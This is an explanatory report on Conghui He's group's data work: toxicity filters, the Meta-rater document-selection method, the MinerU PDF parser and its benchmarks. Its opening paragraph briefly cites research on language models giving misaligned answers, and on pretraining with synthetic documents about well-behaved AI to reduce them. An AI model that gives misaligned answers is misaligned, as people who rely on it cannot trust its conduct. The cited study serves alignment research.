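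There is also evidence that adding text can change a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, from January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models on extra synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect remained after later training. Toxicity filters don't add good examples or screen for stories about badly behaved AI.

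Filtering for toxicity can make bias worse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found that reducing toxicity, including by filtering the training data, made models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Automatic classifiers often give such text high toxicity scores, for instance because it mentions a group that people frequently insult. WanJuan-CC's toxicity classifier, which was trained on Jigsaw's labels, could well have the same problem. The WanJuan-CC team did not report how often its filters removed harmless pages about particular groups.

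## How does the group find and produce high-quality data?

After removing unsafe pages, a developer still has to decide which of the rest are worth training on. Conghui He's group rates documents so that developers can pick the best ones, and it also extracts text from sources that ordinary web corpora handle badly, especially PDFs.

### The argument for data

In short essays on his homepage, Conghui He argues that developers have solved scaling up computing power, but most human knowledge is still stuck in PDFs, scans and handwritten notes that models cannot read. He thinks improving the data gives the best return on investment until someone finds a fundamentally new model architecture.

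Conghui He's main example compares two models from early 2025. Elon Musk's xAI used 200,000 GPUs on Grok 3 for a gain he puts at 10%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek got comparable results from R1 at a fraction of the cost. The example only partly supports his argument, because he credits R1's success to reinforcement learning as well as data. OpenDataLab also lists an interview with him about DeepSeek and the importance of data.

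By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The two views may be closer than they seem, because researchers often count anything that gives the same performance with less compute as algorithmic progress, and better data can do that.

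Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of newer data and newer model designs. They trained small models using different combinations of public designs and public corpora from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

That is good evidence for Conghui He's view, but only for small models. Patel and Han warn that large models have enough spare capacity to learn from mediocre text too. A developer who filters heavily may also have to repeat the same text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger corpus of lower average quality. Much of the research on model design made very large training runs possible rather than improving efficiency.

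### How Meta-rater chooses documents

Developers often rank documents by a single score, such as educational value, and keep the top of the list. With Meta-rater, Zhuang and colleagues combine 25 scores. They started from SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus of 627 billion tokens, and gave every document all 25:

- Eleven are simple text statistics, such as the number of words or the share of capital letters.
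- Three measure how closely the wording resembles books, Wikipedia or mathematical writing.
- Eleven come from small rating models, including WanJuan-CC's advertising and fluency classifiers.

The difficulty is deciding how much each score should count. The team let experiments settle it:

1. Draw a random weight for each score.
2. Give each document a total, Q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₂₅q₂₅, where q is a score and w its weight.
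3. Keep the documents with the highest totals and train a tiny "proxy" model on them, with 18 million parameters.
4. Measure the proxy's loss, meaning how badly it predicts a separate set of validation text.
5. Repeat this with new random weights. The team settled on 256 proxies, since doubling the number added little.
6. Fit a regression model that predicts the loss from the weights.
7. Use the regression to estimate the loss for many untried sets of weights, and average the few best sets.

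The last two steps save most of the work, because the regression can assess a new set of weights without training another model.

Suppose there are only two documents, three scores from 0 to 5, and room to keep one document:

| Document | Professionalism | Reasoning | Cleanliness | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture notes with broken formatting | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
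| Neatly edited hotel description | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The first set of weights keeps the hotel description and the second keeps the lecture notes. If proxies trained on selections like the second predict the validation text better, the regression will favour a low weight for cleanliness. Something like this happened in the real experiment, where cleanliness received 1.2% of the total weight, compared with 4.1% for professionalism, 4.4% for reasoning and 5.6% for educational value, which received the most.

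### What the new ratings measure

Four of the 25 scores are the team's own, each on a scale from 0 to 5:

- **Professionalism** is the amount of expertise a reader needs. A nursery rhyme scores about 1, and an advanced academic paper or a patent scores 5.
- **Readability** is how clear and coherent the text is, including its grammar and spelling.
- **Reasoning** is how much multi-step thinking the text demands of its reader.
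- **Cleanliness** is whether the text looks as if a person edited it, with complete sentences and no stray characters, links or advertisements.

Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rated about 934,000 documents, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 500,000). The team then trained four small classifiers to predict those ratings. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, range from 87% to 92%.

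Those figures measure agreement with Llama, which may be wrong. The team chose Llama because its ratings came closest to GPT-4's on 1,000 test documents, so that choice didn't rely on human judgement either. Some of the published examples look odd. The instructions reserve a reasoning score of 5 for texts such as discussions of complex mathematical models, yet the example with a 5 is a review of a jazz album. An announcement of the first shows at a new venue in Hull gets a 3.

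None of the 25 scores measures toxicity or any other aspect of safety. A fluent, carefully argued pamphlet in favour of violence could score well on all four new ratings, so a developer who uses Meta-rater still needs a separate safety filter.

### Does Meta-rater produce better models?

Zhuang and colleagues trained models from scratch on documents chosen by Meta-rater and on randomly chosen ones, then compared their average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge, common sense and reading:

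| Model size | Training tokens | Random selection | Meta-rater | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 30 billion | 43.78 | 47.01 | 3.23 |
| 3.3 billion parameters | 100 billion | 52.98 | 54.71 | 1.73 |
| 7.2 billion parameters | 150 billion | 52.12 | 55.24 | 3.12 |

At the smallest size, Meta-rater needed 15 billion tokens to match random selection with 30 billion. Most of the improvement was in general knowledge, where accuracy rose by 6.1 points. Common sense and reading each improved by about 1.5 points.

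A developer could get most of this benefit with a simpler method. Selecting data by educational value alone, using a rating model from an earlier project called QuRating, gave 46.16. Adding the other 24 scores and the learned weights raised this by 0.85 points.

The team concludes that the benefit persists in larger models, but the last row of the table is weak evidence for this. With random data, the 7.2-billion-parameter model did worse than the 3.3-billion-parameter one, even though it was more than twice the size and was trained on 50% more text. That suggests a problem with how the team trained the largest models, and the gain of 3.12 might shrink with a better baseline.

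The learned weights are also puzzling, because most are nearly equal, yet a plain average of the scores reached only 44.65. Equal weights would give each of the 25 scores 4%, and 22 of the learned weights are between 3.7% and 5.6%. The main difference from a plain average is that the other three scores get almost no weight. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the plain average's low result to the scores having very different distributions, and to the best weights occupying a small region that is easy to miss.

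Training the proxies takes under 1% of the computing needed to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but rating the documents took about 1.4 times as much as training that model. Someone who trained it only once would therefore use more computing on the ratings than they saved by training on fewer tokens. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, the ratings took 17% as much computing as the training. The team has also published the rated corpus, so others can reuse the scores for free.

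SlimPajama is mostly English, so the experiments provide little evidence about Chinese or the languages in WanJuan SiLu. Variety of sources matters as well as quality. When the team selected only from SlimPajama's Common Crawl pages and left out sources such as books and academic papers, accuracy fell in all three areas, with the largest drop in common sense.

### Turning PDFs into text

A PDF mostly records where each character is on the page, and often does not mark where a paragraph ends or which column comes first. Software that reads straight across a two-column article joins part of a sentence in the left column to part of a different sentence in the right. Scanned pages are even harder because they contain only a picture. Many academic papers, textbooks and reports exist mainly as PDFs, and this kind of text scores highly for professionalism.

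The group produces data with MinerU, which reads the contents of document pages. Version 2.5, from September 2025, uses a single model with 1.2 billion parameters in two steps. The model first uses a reduced image of the whole page to find the headings, paragraphs, tables and formulas and put them in order. It then cuts out each region at full resolution and reads it.

Working in two steps saves computing. The model divides an image into N small patches and compares every patch with every other, which takes about N² comparisons. If it cuts the page into k equal regions and reads them separately, it needs only

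k × (N/k)² = N²/k

comparisons. With ten regions, that is a tenth of the work.

To compare such tools, the group also built OmniDocBench, a collection of pages with hand-checked answers. The current version, 1.6, has 1,651 pages covering ten types of document. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a rival model from Alibaba, calls it the most widely adopted public benchmark for parsing pages. The overall score is an average of three parts:

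overall = [100 × (1 − text edit distance) + formula score + table score] / 3

The edit distance is the share of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the text. For formulas, software draws the model's version and compares its characters with those in the correct one. The table score measures how closely the table's rows, cells and contents match the correct ones. OmniDocBench also tests whether the model puts the parts of a page in the right order, but this does not count towards the overall score.

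Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of page. On an earlier version of the benchmark, *MinerU2.5* (2025) gives an edit distance of about 0.01 for financial reports and 0.12 for notes.

### A test with the architecture held fixed

In April 2026 the group published a paper that comes close to testing Conghui He's argument. In *MinerU2.5-Pro*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture of MinerU2.5 and changed only the data and the training. (The second author is Tianyao He; Conghui He is the last author.) The group had noticed that parsers with very different designs failed on the same difficult pages, and suspected that all of them lacked the same kinds of training data.

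The team increased the training set from under 10 million samples to 65.5 million. People could not label that many, so the team ran three parsers on each sample: MinerU2.5, Baidu's PaddleOCR-VL and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. If MinerU2.5's output matched at least one of the others, the team accepted it and called the sample easy. If the other two matched each other but not MinerU2.5, their output probably corrected a mistake by MinerU2.5, which made these samples the most valuable. If all three differed, the sample was hard and had no reliable label.

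For the hard samples, the team used a larger Qwen model to check the answers. Models are bad at spotting errors in the code for a table, so the software first drew the table and showed it to the model beside the original page. A missing column is much easier to see in a picture than in code. Human experts corrected what was left, which produced 192,000 samples.

The score on OmniDocBench rose at each stage of training:

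| Stage | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 92.98 | |
| Training on the large, automatically labelled set | 94.29 | 1.31 |
| Further training on hard samples | 95.25 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.69 | 0.44 |

Wang and colleagues go too far in attributing all 2.71 points to data. The last 0.44 came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for doing well on the same measures that OmniDocBench uses for text, formulas and tables. MinerU2.5-Pro also took more computing to train. Its first stage went through 65.5 million samples, while the same stage for MinerU2.5 went through 6.9 million twice. A fair test of the data's effect would also hold computing fixed. Many of the new labels came from other companies' models, some far larger, so part of what MinerU2.5-Pro learned came from models trained with much more computing.

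The group also revised the benchmark in the same paper. The old version could give almost no credit for a correct formula if the model split its lines differently from the answer key. Version 1.6 fixes this and adds 296 hard pages, which the team kept out of the training data. On the original 1,355 pages, a rival, GLM-OCR, scored slightly higher than MinerU2.5-Pro (96.19 against 96.12). MinerU2.5-Pro ranked first overall because it led by about two points on the pages the group added. It outscored MinerU2.5 on both sets, by 2.89 points on the original pages and 2.43 on the new ones.

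### How MinerU does in other people's tests

Outside researchers have found a similar improvement. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a benchmark of 1,475 pages newly generated so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. The researchers tested each page as a clean image, with simulated damage, and after it was actually photographed or shared online. MinerU2.5-Pro averaged 70.1, compared with 67.7 for MinerU2.5.

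Tables and formulas account for all of that gain. The table score rose from 73.6 to 79.3 and the formula score from 56.0 to 59.9, but the text score fell from 73.4 to 71.0. The lower text score is a drawback for a tool that prepares training data, because most documents consist mainly of prose. *Dr. DocBench* (2026), a test on expert-level documents, also found MinerU strongest on tables, where it beat every general-purpose model tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. MinerU made more errors on text than some of those models.

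The new data seems to have helped most with low-quality images. On photographed and scanned copies of OmniDocBench pages, *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) reports scores of 88.96 for MinerU2.5-Pro and 85.61 for its predecessor.

MinerU2.5-Pro no longer leads on OmniDocBench. In September 2026, *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) listed TeleOCR at 96.87, Xiaomi's system at 96.83 and OvisOCR2 at 96.58. A month later, *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reported 96.74 for Alibaba's newer model. All four have at most 1.2 billion parameters, so these gains did not come from larger models.

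Despite these high scores, parsing does not appear to be nearly solved, since the best of the 58 models on PureDocBench averaged only 79.7. Neither benchmark measures whether a language model learns more from better-parsed documents.

### Web pages and fine-tuning data

The group also tested whether extracting text from web pages more accurately improves the models trained on it. Common Crawl stores each page's code, which mixes the article with menus, cookie notices and links to other stories. Many corpora use fixed rules to find the article, and these can drop a formula or run the cells of a table together. For its AICC corpus, the group used a language model to decide what to keep, and it reports that the finer extraction produces better models. Running a model on billions of pages is expensive, so the group also developed Dripper, which does the same task with a lightweight model.

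*OpenDataArena* (2025), also from OpenDataLab, compares more than 120 datasets on 22 benchmarks. These datasets are for the later phases of training, such as those that teach a model to follow instructions or solve mathematical problems. The project aims to train the same model in the same way on each dataset, so that differences in the results come from the data. Like Meta-rater's proxies, this measures the quality of data by what a model learns from it, so a dataset can rank highly only if it teaches something the chosen benchmarks test.
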